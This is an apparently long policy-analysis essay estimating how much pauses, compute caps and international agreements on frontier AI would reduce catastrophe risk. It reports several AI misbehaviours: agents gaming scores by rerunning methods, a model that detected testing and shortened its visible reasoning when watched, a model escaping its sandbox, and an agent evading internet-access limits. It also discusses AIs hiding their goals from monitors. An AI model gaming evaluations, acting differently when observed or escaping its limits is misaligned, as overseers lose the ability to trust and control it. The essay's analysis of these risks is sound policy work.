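Suppose agents close 85 percent of every gap they can measure, and hazard falls in proportion. If the measured failures cause 90 percent of the hazard, this removes 77 percent of it, but if they cause only 10 percent, it removes less than 9 percent. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and hazard may not fall in proportion to test scores. A model that deceives people less often could still do so on the one occasion when it would cause a catastrophe.

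Multiplying a two-day result also can't show how much a month of research would achieve. Once agents have closed most of a gap, another two days on the same failure can achieve much less, and further progress depends on somebody finding the next failure and building a test for it. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. If they don't, much of the knowledge fades, which is what makes an early pause wasteful in Gan's model.

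Bowkis and colleagues argue that the hardest part of alignment research is judging what the test results mean when taken together. Developers cannot safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, which may all share the same flaw. If ten independent tests each miss a misaligned AI half the time, all ten will miss it in about one case in a thousand, but if they have the same blind spot, all ten will miss it half the time. Using AIs built from the same model to do this research may make the problem worse, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Training them to satisfy human reviewers also leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.

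This kind of judgment could also limit how much AI speeds up the field. If it makes up half the work and AI cannot help with it, even finishing the other half instantly would only double the overall speed.

Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. They could often spot the cheating because the agents described their plans in their written reasoning, which later models may not do.

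### What would measure it

To measure how much a month of safety research reduces risk, researchers would have to compare how dangerous equally capable systems are before and after a known amount of safety work. They could count serious warning signs in one system during realistic use, such as attempts to escape monitoring or sabotage research, and count again after months of work. People who did not design the fixes should do the counting.

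If such a system produced 100 warning signs a month and research reduced that number by 8.3 percent each month, the count would fall to about 92 after one month, a change that chance alone could easily cause. After a year it would fall to about 35, which would be hard to mistake for chance. Without a pause, companies replace their systems too often for a year-long comparison, so a pause would make research productivity easier to measure.

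Researchers would then need to apply the same methods to a stronger system to see how much of the protection carries over. They would also need to know how warning signs relate to catastrophe, because an AI that learned to hide its goals would produce fewer warning signs without being any safer. Outside assessors could estimate the remaining risk. The accuracy of their forecasts of lesser incidents would give some idea of how far to trust them, but researchers could not check their forecasts of catastrophe in the same way, because that would require enough catastrophes to compare the forecasts with.

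thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published how its base models' ability to predict text has changed over time, and has suggested this as a measure of capability progress. Safety research has no comparable measure.

Gan's guarantees require only a lower limit on productivity, so a regulator might not need an exact figure. In his scenario, the regulator could guarantee both the risk cap and a delay of no more than a year if there were evidence that a month of research at the usual share removes at least 5.8 percent of later hazard.

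## Fixed-term pauses, indefinite moratoria and the restart

Safety research makes a dangerous system safer only if researchers finish it before the system arrives. A six-week pause can delay dangerous AI by only two or three days, because other research continues during the pause. A risk estimate should therefore use the effective delay, which people can disagree about even when they agree on how productive safety research is.

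### From rules to delays

The estimate of two or three days is for postponing one pretraining run. It comes from the AI Futures Project's model of AI takeoff, which Lifland also used to estimate the effect of waiting periods. In that model, if companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new AI system for AI research, full automation of that research is delayed by about 2 months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

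A wait can delay the later milestone by more than its own length because it applies to each new model. Developers start using the first model late, so they finish its successor late, and then they have to wait again. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same takeoff model to estimate that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that the delays don't add up in full because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

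Gould and Bostock were checking the claim in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If the trend between their two results continues, a wait of about six months would delay those capabilities by one year.

Lifland assumes that the rule covers every small improvement, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed it only for models with significantly greater capabilities. Lifland's broader reading favors a long estimated delay. Some of the parameters behind the estimates are also judgments. For its August estimates, the AI Futures Project used Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own median values. Lifland reports "high uncertainty" about the results for the 60-to-90-day rule.

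In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting companies to using 15 percent of their computing power for capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (the period when AI rapidly improves itself) by a year. The limit would cover experiments, training, data generation and any internal use of AI that supports them. In their illustration of a slightly looser limit, a company cuts this work from 64 percent of its computing power to 19 percent and uses most of the freed computing power to serve customers. They say they are not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

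Gan's fitted rate, at which each month of research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard, gives a rough estimate of how much these delays would reduce risk. The last column starts from the 75 percent risk in the AI Futures Project's worked example.

| Measure | Effective delay | Later hazard removed | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run postponed by six weeks | 2–3 days | under 1% | 74.8% |
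| 14-day wait for each new model | 4 weeks | 8% | 72% |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | 3.5–5 months | 26–35% | 59–64% |
| 15% cap on capability research | 1 year | 64% | 39% |

Neither Lifland nor Larsen and Dean made this calculation, which leaves out the danger from existing systems during the extra time. Gan worked backward from two illustrative numbers to get his rate. Larsen and Dean also seem more pessimistic than the bottom row, since they call a year's delay "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover". But whatever the rate of safety progress, postponing the training run adds less than a hundredth as much research time as the cap does.

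### What builds up during a pause

A pause stops some inputs to AI progress while others keep growing. Factories may keep making chips, and companies may keep building data centers. The AI Futures Project considered a pause in which companies must use all their computing power to serve customers. Even then, it expected engineers to keep making models cheaper to run, and it thought companies might generate training data and store it for later.

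Research on algorithms is harder to stop because much of it needs little computing power. In 2023 Barnett cited an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision had halved about every nine months. A shortage of chips might push researchers toward efficiency gains they now neglect.

AI Impacts argues in *Cruxes for overhang* that a limit on training leads to faster progress later only if developers can largely catch up to where they would have been, and either the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it.

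A simple model from LessWrong, *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, helps to show how catching up works. It measures capability by effective training compute, a stock E that grows at the rate

dE/dt = P × S

Here P is the performance of the training hardware and S is the efficiency of the software. When training stops, E stops growing, but P and S can keep rising. Once training resumes, E grows faster than before the pause.

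Suppose, using invented figures, that P normally grows 2.5-fold a year and S fourfold, so that E grows tenfold. All frontier training then stops for 12 months. Companies keep adding chips at the usual rate, but without large experiments their software efficiency only doubles.

1. When training resumes, P × S is 2.5 × 2, or five times what it was when the pause began.
2. A system that was 12 months away at that point needs ten times the original E.
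3. Starting from the higher rate, with normal growth from then on, developers reach it in 5.4 months instead of 12.
4. It arrives 17.4 months after the pause began, so the effective delay is 5.4 months.

The next table changes what keeps growing during the pause.

| Growth during the 12-month pause | P × S at the restart | Effective delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | 12 months |
| Software at half speed | 2 times | 8.9 months |
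| Chips at full speed, software at half speed | 5 times | 5.4 months |
| Chips and software at full speed | 10 times | 3.3 months |

At Gan's rate, 5.4 extra months of research remove 37 percent of later hazard, compared with 64 percent for a full year. Gan's basic 12-month pause keeps the full 64 percent reduction because he assumes that the company gains no new chips during the pause.

The delay also depends on how close the dangerous system was when the pause began. If chips keep improving at full speed and software at half speed, a system that was two months away arrives 10.5 months late, while one that was two years away arrives 3.8 months late. Overhang is therefore a much weaker objection to pausing shortly before a dangerous system would arrive than to pausing early, which supports Greenblatt's preference for a late pause.

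An early pause can leave less time later. In the same example, developers normally need six months to get from the system that was six months away to the one that was 12 months away, but after the restart they need only 3.5 months. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* makes the general point that a pause that ends before the critical period may not add to the time available during that period, and may shorten it. The essay recommends brakes that regulators can adjust as they learn more, such as a cap that rises at a variable rate or a variable tax.

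### How much developers could catch up

Nobody has halted frontier AI everywhere and then restarted it, so the evidence on catching up after a pause is indirect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithms improve through experiments, which need computing power. In its model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. If that is right, companies cut off from large experiments could not accumulate a full year's worth of software improvements. But the paper calls the assumption contestable and notes that it rules out a takeoff driven by software alone.

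Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another reason to doubt an instant jump. The bigger the increase in computing power, the longer companies need between starting a project and releasing a product. Investors unsure of their returns also tend to wait to see how one generation of products sells before funding the next. During a long pause, they would have no new frontier products to judge by, so they might fund fewer data centers. But if construction continued anyway, much of the lead time would have passed by the restart.

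The AI Futures Project worries about stockpiles of unused chips mainly under international agreements, which could last for years. It calls these chips "dry tinder" that could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement dissolved. *AI 2040* therefore includes a scheme called "mutually assured compute destruction", presumably to stop either country from racing ahead with its stockpile. The group thinks a domestic slowdown needs such a scheme less.

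### How a pause ends

The risk of a sudden jump depends partly on the rule for ending the pause. The second row of this table is a guess based on companies' incentives.

| | Fixed term | Until developers meet a condition | Indefinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it ends | On a set date | When the next step looks safe enough | When governments decide to lift it |
| Reason to stockpile chips | Strong, because companies know the date | Moderate | Weak, if investors expect it to last |
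| How it could fail | The research is unfinished | Regulators approve an unsafe system, or nobody can meet the condition | It collapses suddenly, or outlasts the danger |

The length of a conditional pause can depend on what researchers find. In Bostrom's model with safety tests, safe systems launch years earlier on average than dangerous ones, so no fixed term can suit both.

But somebody has to judge whether developers have met the condition. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model detected about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that its written reasoning was much shorter when it was told that someone was reading it. The researchers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it. If tests are this hard to interpret, a strict condition for ending a pause could prolong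 it for decades, and a loose one could let developers do almost anything.

Lifland's group seems to have become warier of conditions based on assessed risk or capability. In August, it called limits on each company's assessed risk its ideal. By December, Lifland saw more promise in caps on research computing power than in Amodei's proposal to block models that reach certain capability levels without better safeguards. A regulator can enforce a cap without knowing how dangerous a particular model is.

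#### Karnofsky on a partial pause

Holden Karnofsky warned in 2023 that people who campaigned for a full pause might get only a partial one. A government might temporarily ban large training runs without restricting work on chips, algorithms or improvements to finished models. Companies might then "unpause" by finding a training method that the ban did not cover, or by adopting safety measures that looked good but were too weak. People might also decide that the campaigners had raised a false alarm. Karnofsky thought progress afterward could be much faster than if nobody had paused, and the international race more intense.

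He thought, for example, that an American law against training anything more powerful than existing models would probably be good if it had broad public support and lasted until scientists had a convincing way to limit the risk. He thought a set of executive orders would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the other party would probably cancel them when it next took power. He had little confidence in either judgment.

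Neither example limits chips or algorithms, so both would allow an overhang. They differ mainly in public support and in how likely the rule is to end suddenly. AI Impacts says a sudden end is one of the two conditions a jump requires. Supporters of a pause can therefore answer Karnofsky by asking for the more durable version. They can also plan to restart in small steps, as he did for his ideal pause.

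#### Barnett on a pause that never ends

Barnett worried in 2023 that a pause might last too long. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would restrict advanced AI indefinitely and delay it by more than ten years. Governments could do this by banning advanced AI openly, regulating it so strictly that nobody could build it, or repeatedly extending a temporary pause. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy was initially set for three months but became part of a permanent phase-out.

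He expected governments to extend an AI pause by default. Nobody can prove that an AI is not hiding its intentions, so developers might fail for decades to show that a system was safe. A longer pause would also mean a bigger jump at the end, which would make governments more reluctant to end it.

Of the precedents he cites, the bans on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests have lasted, but the moratoria on recombinant DNA research in 1974 and gain-of-function research in 2014 were brief. An expiry date would make an endless pause less likely, but it would also give companies a date to stockpile for. In the 2023 post, Barnett counted more time for safety research as a benefit, but he presumed that this benefit would diminish as a pause grew longer, while the drawbacks could grow and eventually outweigh it. Someone who expects research to keep lowering the risk for decades has less reason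 to fear an extension. Barnett thought a very long pause would need a global police state, but he granted that even this would be the lesser evil if catastrophe were clearly imminent.

The voluntary pauses of 2026 are weak evidence against his forecast, because companies under competitive pressure stopped for weeks rather than years. A government ban would be harder to end than a company's own pause.

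#### Bostrom on badly run pauses

Bostrom's 2026 paper lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He attaches no probabilities to them. Several concern the pause itself:

- It comes too early, people decide it was pointless, and they refuse to pause again when it would help.
- An exemption for national security moves AI work into the military, where there is less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work.
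- The economy shrinks, and people start to see the world as a fight over limited resources.
- It lasts until people can run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware, which nobody could govern.
- A short moratorium turns into a permanent ban, and nobody ever gets the benefits of superintelligence.

Campaigning for a pause could cause other harms even if no government agreed to one. If warnings are ignored and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to those who gave them. Campaigners could intensify the race by drawing governments' attention to AI's strategic value, and some of their supporters could turn violent. Companies might unite against the campaign and exclude safety researchers. These harms matter to someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause, but they don't belong in an estimate of what a pause would do once in force.

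Bostrom himself offers part of the reply, which is that a failed campaign might still increase funding for safety research, as a more acceptable alternative to pausing, and lead people to prepare more seriously for AGI. Good design would prevent some of the other harms. For example, governments could include military projects in the pause and start it at a defined level of capability.

The remedies partly conflict, however, so avoiding one harm may mean accepting more of another. An expiry date guards against a permanent ban but makes a sudden restart more likely. Limits on chip production reduce the overhang but need a stronger system of control, which Bostrom also lists as a harm. Gan's estimates leave these harms out because he models a pause that works as intended.

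### The companies' own pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources toward safety. 80,000 Hours describes a pause of a few weeks in the company's biggest training run.

OpenAI paused again in September. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that the pause covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that OpenAI says it hurt the company's competitive position. The pause followed several security incidents. In one, an agent in a training task got around limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot service. At the start of December, it was still unclear whether the pause had ended, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında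 Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. It says the delay was unrelated to any incident. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continues and that Anthropic will postpone the run again if its safeguards are not good enough in January. The company may still use a new model for safety and security research during the 14-day wait.

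Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. This may matter more than the two or three days Lifland's model gives for the postponement. In Greenblatt's arithmetic, increasing the share of effort devoted to safety research counts as much as a proportional increase in time.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when the training starts. It still argues that the schedule changed, because Anthropic had told investors in October of a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. Meanwhile, the company released new models on 9 November. It had also held back its Mythos model from February to June. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*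 observes of such delays in general that they do not slow the growth of capabilities.

Neither company appears to have published an estimate of how much risk its pause avoided. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants companies to slow down. He hopes the risks will be "very small" but gives no probability. Outsiders could estimate the effect of either pause only if they knew the company's original schedule, how much of the lost time it made up afterward, and what its safety researchers achieved during the pause.

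## Compliance, evasion and leakage

People can agree on how fast safety research works and how long a pause would delay dangerous systems, and still disagree about the pause because only some of them expect governments and companies to keep it. Suppose a pause would lower the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points if everyone kept it and raise it by 5 points if someone broke it. With a 60 percent chance of full compliance, the expected reduction is

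0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 5 = 10 points

This pause would lower the expected risk if the chance of compliance were above 20 percent. The threshold is higher for people who expect less from safety research. If a broken pause still adds 5 points of risk but a kept pause removes only 1, the chance of compliance must be above 83 percent.

Most published estimates of the risk reduction assume that people keep the pause or obey the rules. These include the figures from Gan, Greenblatt, Bostrom and Houlden, and those in the AI Futures Project's worked example. Lifland's 28 percent figure for an international slowdown is a partial exception, because it also allows for badly run versions of the plan.

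Longer pauses need a larger discount because people have more time to break them. The next table uses the reductions that the doubling rule gave earlier for a 30 percent baseline. For illustration, it assumes a 10 percent annual chance that the pause collapses and a 5-point penalty if it does.

| Length of pause | Points removed if kept | Chance of being kept | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
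| 1 year | 13 | 90% | 11 |
| 2 years | 15 | 81% | 11 |
| 5 years | 17 | 59% | 8 |
| 10 years | 18 | 35% | 3 |

The table understates the benefit of long pauses, because a pause that collapses in its eighth year would still have given researchers seven years. But compliance can determine which length is best. If a ten-year pause removed 26 points, twice as much as a one-year pause (the ratio Kokotajlo guessed), its expected reduction would be about 6 points, still less than for a one-year pause. With a 2 percent yearly chance of collapse, the ten-year pause's expected reduction would be about 20 points, compared with 13 for one year.

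### How long a halted leader stays ahead

A country that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower nears a halted leader, and a six-month lead can therefore last longer than six months.

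If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, then

catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader halts. Without diffusion the ratio is 1. With u at 3.9, the ratio is 2, and a six-month lead lasts 12 months. In Gan's full model, where research accelerates, the 12 months require 81 percent of the follower's initial progress to come from diffusion.

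Gan inferred the rate of diffusion from the 12 months and the size of the lead, both taken from the AI Futures Project, rather than measuring it. In the simpler formula, a four-month lead would imply that diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead 58 percent. The calibration also implies that the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would allow. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, told Nautilus that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI, but the true share could still be well above 1.7 percent. If diffusion supplied 41 percent of the follower's progress instead of 81 percent, a follower six months behind would catch up in 7.6 months.

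### When one country slows down alone

Gan also calculates the global risk of catastrophe if the leading country restrains its companies while the follower races. The middle column below shows the risk if the first country to complete the takeoff period ends the danger from both countries' AI, perhaps by intervening against the other's systems. The right-hand column shows the risk if each country's AI stays dangerous until that country completes the period.

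| Rule in the leading country | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if both have to finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, freed computing power goes to safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all computing power goes to customers | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 25% of computing power for safety, no slowdown | 57% | 99% |
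| Research must use an older model | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly cap on risk | 97% | 99% |

In the middle column, the last two rules are more dangerous than a race. For the leading country's own systems alone, the older-model rule lowers the risk from 75 percent to 68 percent, and the cap lowers it to 65 percent. But both rules slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff period, when its systems are already very capable. The follower then draws close to the leader, with equally capable systems but less safety research. Limiting the share of computing power used for capability research works much better because it spreads the delay over the whole period.

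The two harmful rules resemble Amodei's waiting period and the monthly risk limits that the AI Futures Project favors. Gan tested particular settings of each rule, so his figures are not forecasts for either proposal. They are a reason to check whether any estimate of a domestic rule's effect includes foreign developers.

A 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27 percent risk, only 2 points less than if the leader pauses alone. The larger gain comes from a longer pause. A lone leader loses its lead after about 12 months, whereas a joint pause can last 24 months and leave a 7 percent risk, or 36 months and leave a 2.3 percent risk. Those low figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger. If both have to finish, a joint 24-month pause leaves a 79 percent risk.

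### An agreement with a clock

Continuing a joint pause requires each country to believe that the other is not cheating. In Gan's model, each government either pauses or secretly advances, and its payoffs are:

- 2.5 if both keep the agreement
- 3.2 if it advances secretly and the rival does not respond in time
- 1.0 in an open race
- 0.6 if it waits while the rival advances

If inspectors catch a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own program and both end up in the open race. The agreement then has to pass two tests:

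1. Cheating pays 1.0 if caught in time and 3.2 otherwise, so a government prefers to comply if the chance of being caught is at least 32 percent.
2. Complying is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

At Gan's assumed monitoring cost, an agreement can pass both tests only if the country that keeps its word has at least 6.89 months to detect and answer a secret advance. The leader has 12 months at the start of the pause, but both countries keep adding chips, so a secret program that starts later can move faster. The time falls to 8.61 months after one year and to 5.74 months after two, even though the gap between the two countries' systems has not changed. It drops below 6.89 months 18.9 months into the pause. After that, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to either country, and both would rather race.

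The date changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Last month at which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both do as much safety research as the leader, and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
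| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |

Matched safety research helps because it lowers the assumed risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, which makes the agreement more valuable and cheating less tempting. The 31.8 months for cheaper monitoring is partly a limit of the model, because the example pause lasts 36 months and by then would end before a cheater could catch up.

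Gan derives the game's payoffs from the values he gives to survival and to control over AI, and he says no evidence guides those values. The game also uses lower risks than his own scenario, with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in an open race instead of about 80 percent. With the scenario's risks, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate the follower's cheating than restart, so threatening to restart does not deter the follower. If the leading country's full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, cooperation lasts until month 0.1.

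The model also counts being overtaken temporarily as a decisive loss. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause would pass the frozen leader, but the leader would still finish the takeoff period first after restarting. A government that cared only about finishing first would have little to fear from such a cheater. The model therefore gives good reason to expect that the time to respond shrinks as chips accumulate, but hardly any support for the specific estimate of month 18.9.

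Deterrence in this model is also weaker than it may sound. With just enough monitoring to deter cheating at the start of the pause, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret program, and a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 that either would pay. The agreement therefore depends on governments not wanting to gamble. This matters for a risk estimate because a leader who misjudges the odds, or likes gambling, could break the pause even if the monitoring works as planned.

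### Plan A's five-year halt

Plan A would halt capability gains for 60 months, from 2035 until about 2040. Every date in the table is well before month 60. If Gan's equations still held at month 60, the leader would have only a little over one month to respond to a secret advance.

But the cheating follower in Gan's example secretly uses its whole research program, which Plan A's inspections are meant to prevent. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a brief summary of the scenario, gives a target of tracking 98.5 percent of AI chips at audited sites. Gan did not model a cheater with only the untracked chips, but his equations allow a rough calculation. Research speed in his model rises with the square root of computing power, so a cheater with a quarter of the chips works half as fast. Because the countries in his model double their research capacity every year, each fourfold cut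 in hidden chips delays the last supportable date by 12 months. Limiting the cheater to 1.5 percent of the follower's usual computing power would move that date from month 18.9 to about month 55, close to the length of Plan A's halt.

This calculation treats the two pauses as comparable, although Gan's begins when AI can automate coding and Plan A halts at the level of top human experts. It also keeps Gan's payoffs and price for monitoring, and leaves out the possibility that a government might gather untracked chips from other countries. Still, it suggests that the share of chips inspectors can find matters at least as much as the size of the lead.

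*Plan A* estimates that less than 1.5 percent of the world's computing power would be hidden. One branch of the scenario assumes a covert project with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022), or a quarter of a percent of the roughly 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029. This figure is an assumption in a story, and *Additional Research for Plan A* describes the modeling of covert projects as a best guess with continuing "substantial uncertainty". Team members had different intuitions about it while writing the scenario.

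Hidden chips would matter more if somebody found a much more efficient way to train AI. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this likely and feared a superhuman system that ran on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power, so a small project would make little progress. A third asked what would keep the agreement stable once both governments knew an extremely efficient method, since each could then secretly run superintelligent systems.

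Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A needs declarations covering about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years. He writes that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist and core work on inspections has not started or is behind schedule. The summary of Plan A allows one to two years to develop the technology and assumes it will take ten years for untrackable computing power to become feasible. If those ten years began with the deal in 2029, they would end just before superintelligence arrives in the scenario.

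### What inspectors would have to find

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement and a proposal for a "hardwired" pause would also restrain AI by controlling chips, but they allow different uses than Plan A does.

| | Plan A | The institute's draft agreement | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may continue | Training at audited sites, until the halt at top-expert level | Running existing models, but no large-scale training | Running approved models, perhaps with training at declared scientific sites |
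| What inspectors must find | 98.5 to 99% of AI computing power | Every cluster of chips above a trivial size | The vast majority of chips that can train frontier models |

According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the draft agreement aims to locate all non-trivial clusters and then check what their chips are doing. Large training runs are easier to stop because they need so many chips. The agreement would also restrict some AI research, and a capable existing model can do research on relatively few chips. The paper therefore concludes that monitoring how models are used could give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters. Even then, monitoring could not rule out research at a secret site.

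On the institute's side, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says it appears possible for states to identify and monitor all the relevant facilities with minimal impact on consumer hardware. It stresses how concentrated chipmaking is, while the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) stresses how few actors own enough chips for frontier development.

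#### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a hardwired pause, which would replace chips that can train frontier models with inference-only chips, which can only run existing models. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three of the researchers argue that such a pause could last a decade or more.

They rely mainly on the scale that cheating would require. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. According to Mint, going significantly beyond it would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the cheater would have to persuade the world throughout that the chips were doing something else. Fithian concedes that the tools for checking this are still in development.

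A hardwired pause could also slow, or even reverse, the loss of response time in Gan's model. That time shrinks because countries keep adding chips that a secret program could use. If all new chips could run only approved models, and governments retired the old ones, a secret program would have fewer chips each year. The hardwired proposal appears to contain no estimate of this effect, but the effect may be the strongest argument for controlling the type of chip instead of only counting chips.

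More efficient training would reduce the number of chips needed to cheat. If the necessary computing power halved every nine months, as in the computer-vision estimate that Barnett cited, matching Astra after ten years would take about ten chips instead of 100,000. If halving took three years, it would still take about 10,000. A pause would probably slow this progress, because many experiments need large numbers of chips, but the authors acknowledge that cheating could become easier to hide and that how long the pause could last depends on how fast training improves.

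Existing models can also become more useful without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes giving a model more computing power when it answers a question as the dominant way to produce new capabilities at the frontier today. Inference-only chips would not prevent this, and governments might approve a model as safe before anyone had run it with a hundred times as much computing power. An estimate of how much a hardwired pause reduces risk would have to account for some continuing gains in capability.

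#### The cost of checking

None of the three proposals has a published estimate of how quickly inspectors would find a violation. Gan's 31 months is the longest average detection time that would still deter cheating in his example, not an estimate of how quickly real inspectors could detect it.

Distrust could also make a pause much more expensive. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that if governments do not believe the monitoring works, they might as a last resort switch off their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. They would then lose the income from existing models as well as the benefits of new ones. In Gan's model, doubling the cost of monitoring prevents an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that near-term research and policy could reduce both the costs and the security concerns, which would bring the world closer to the 31.8 months in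 Gan's model.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for explaining in detail how governments would make computing power visible but not how they would make decisions together. Two governments could agree on every chip count and still disagree about whether an AI is safe enough to train further.

### Defection and the record of arms control

Critics of a treaty expect rivals to break it no matter how much inspectors can detect. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Five recognized states had nuclear weapons when governments ratified it, and four more have built them since. The article argues that American power did far more than the treaty to stop the spread. Most allies gave up building a bomb because they trusted the United States to defend them, and the treaty did not deter North Korea or Pakistan.

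Of the four countries, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they show what can happen outside an agreement. North Korea joined and later withdrew. One member out of nearly two hundred has therefore built a bomb. That is a good record of compliance, though most members probably never wanted nuclear weapons and many could not have built them. The United States and China want advanced AI and are the two countries best able to build it, so their compliance with a pause could be much worse.

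Gan draws on agreements between countries that had the means to cheat. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic weapons without trusting each other, and an American assessment of the START treaty treated detecting a violation, judging its importance and responding in time as separate tasks. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes the related system for nuclear material, in which states declare what they have, inspectors check the declared sites, and further checks are meant to detect secret ones. An AI agreement could use the same steps. But a few hidden warheads would hardly have changed the balance between nuclear rivals that already had large arsenals, while a few months of hidden AI progress might change it a great deal.

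The Berkeley researchers address the risk of defection with a repeated game model, in which a government that cheats loses the benefits of cooperation for years afterward. The threat of that loss deters cheating if the government expects the game to continue. A government that thought a secret advance would give it permanent control of AI would not worry much about future rounds. The researchers also admit that American and Chinese policymakers may not be patient enough for the threat to work.

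The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a useful comparison because it also aimed to leave time for a response, by keeping Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its limits. The United States nevertheless left in May 2018, 28 months after the agreement took effect, when a new president judged it a bad deal. Better inspections would not have prevented the withdrawal. Gan's example leaves out such a reversal because the value each country places on cooperation stays the same throughout the pause.

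## Forecasts and expert surveys of risk under a pause

Most published estimates of a pause's effect come from people who have taken a public position on pausing. Forecasters with good track records could provide a check on these estimates, but there seems to be no published forecast of the risk of catastrophe both with and without a pause. A forecasting question with few responses would be easy to miss, though. Forecasters have answered several related questions.

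### The nearest questions

In spring 2023, Metaculus, a forecasting site, and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop for about 20 forecasters and AI experts. On average, five or six people answered each question. Some questions compared the future with and without a policy. The median forecast was a 90 percent chance that AI agents would start improving the software that lets them act on their own. If a rule stopped language models from calling themselves through their programming interfaces, the chance fell to 67 percent. Adding a ban on openly releasing the strongest models lowered it to 60 percent. These forecasts don't estimate the risk of catastrophe, but a question about a pause could take the same form.

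One of the workshop's four scenarios, "The Pause Perdures", describes a 2030 in which no AI is much more capable than GPT-4. In the participants' story, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians, and the scandal leads to a treaty banning very large training runs. Metaculus published no probability of catastrophe for the scenario.

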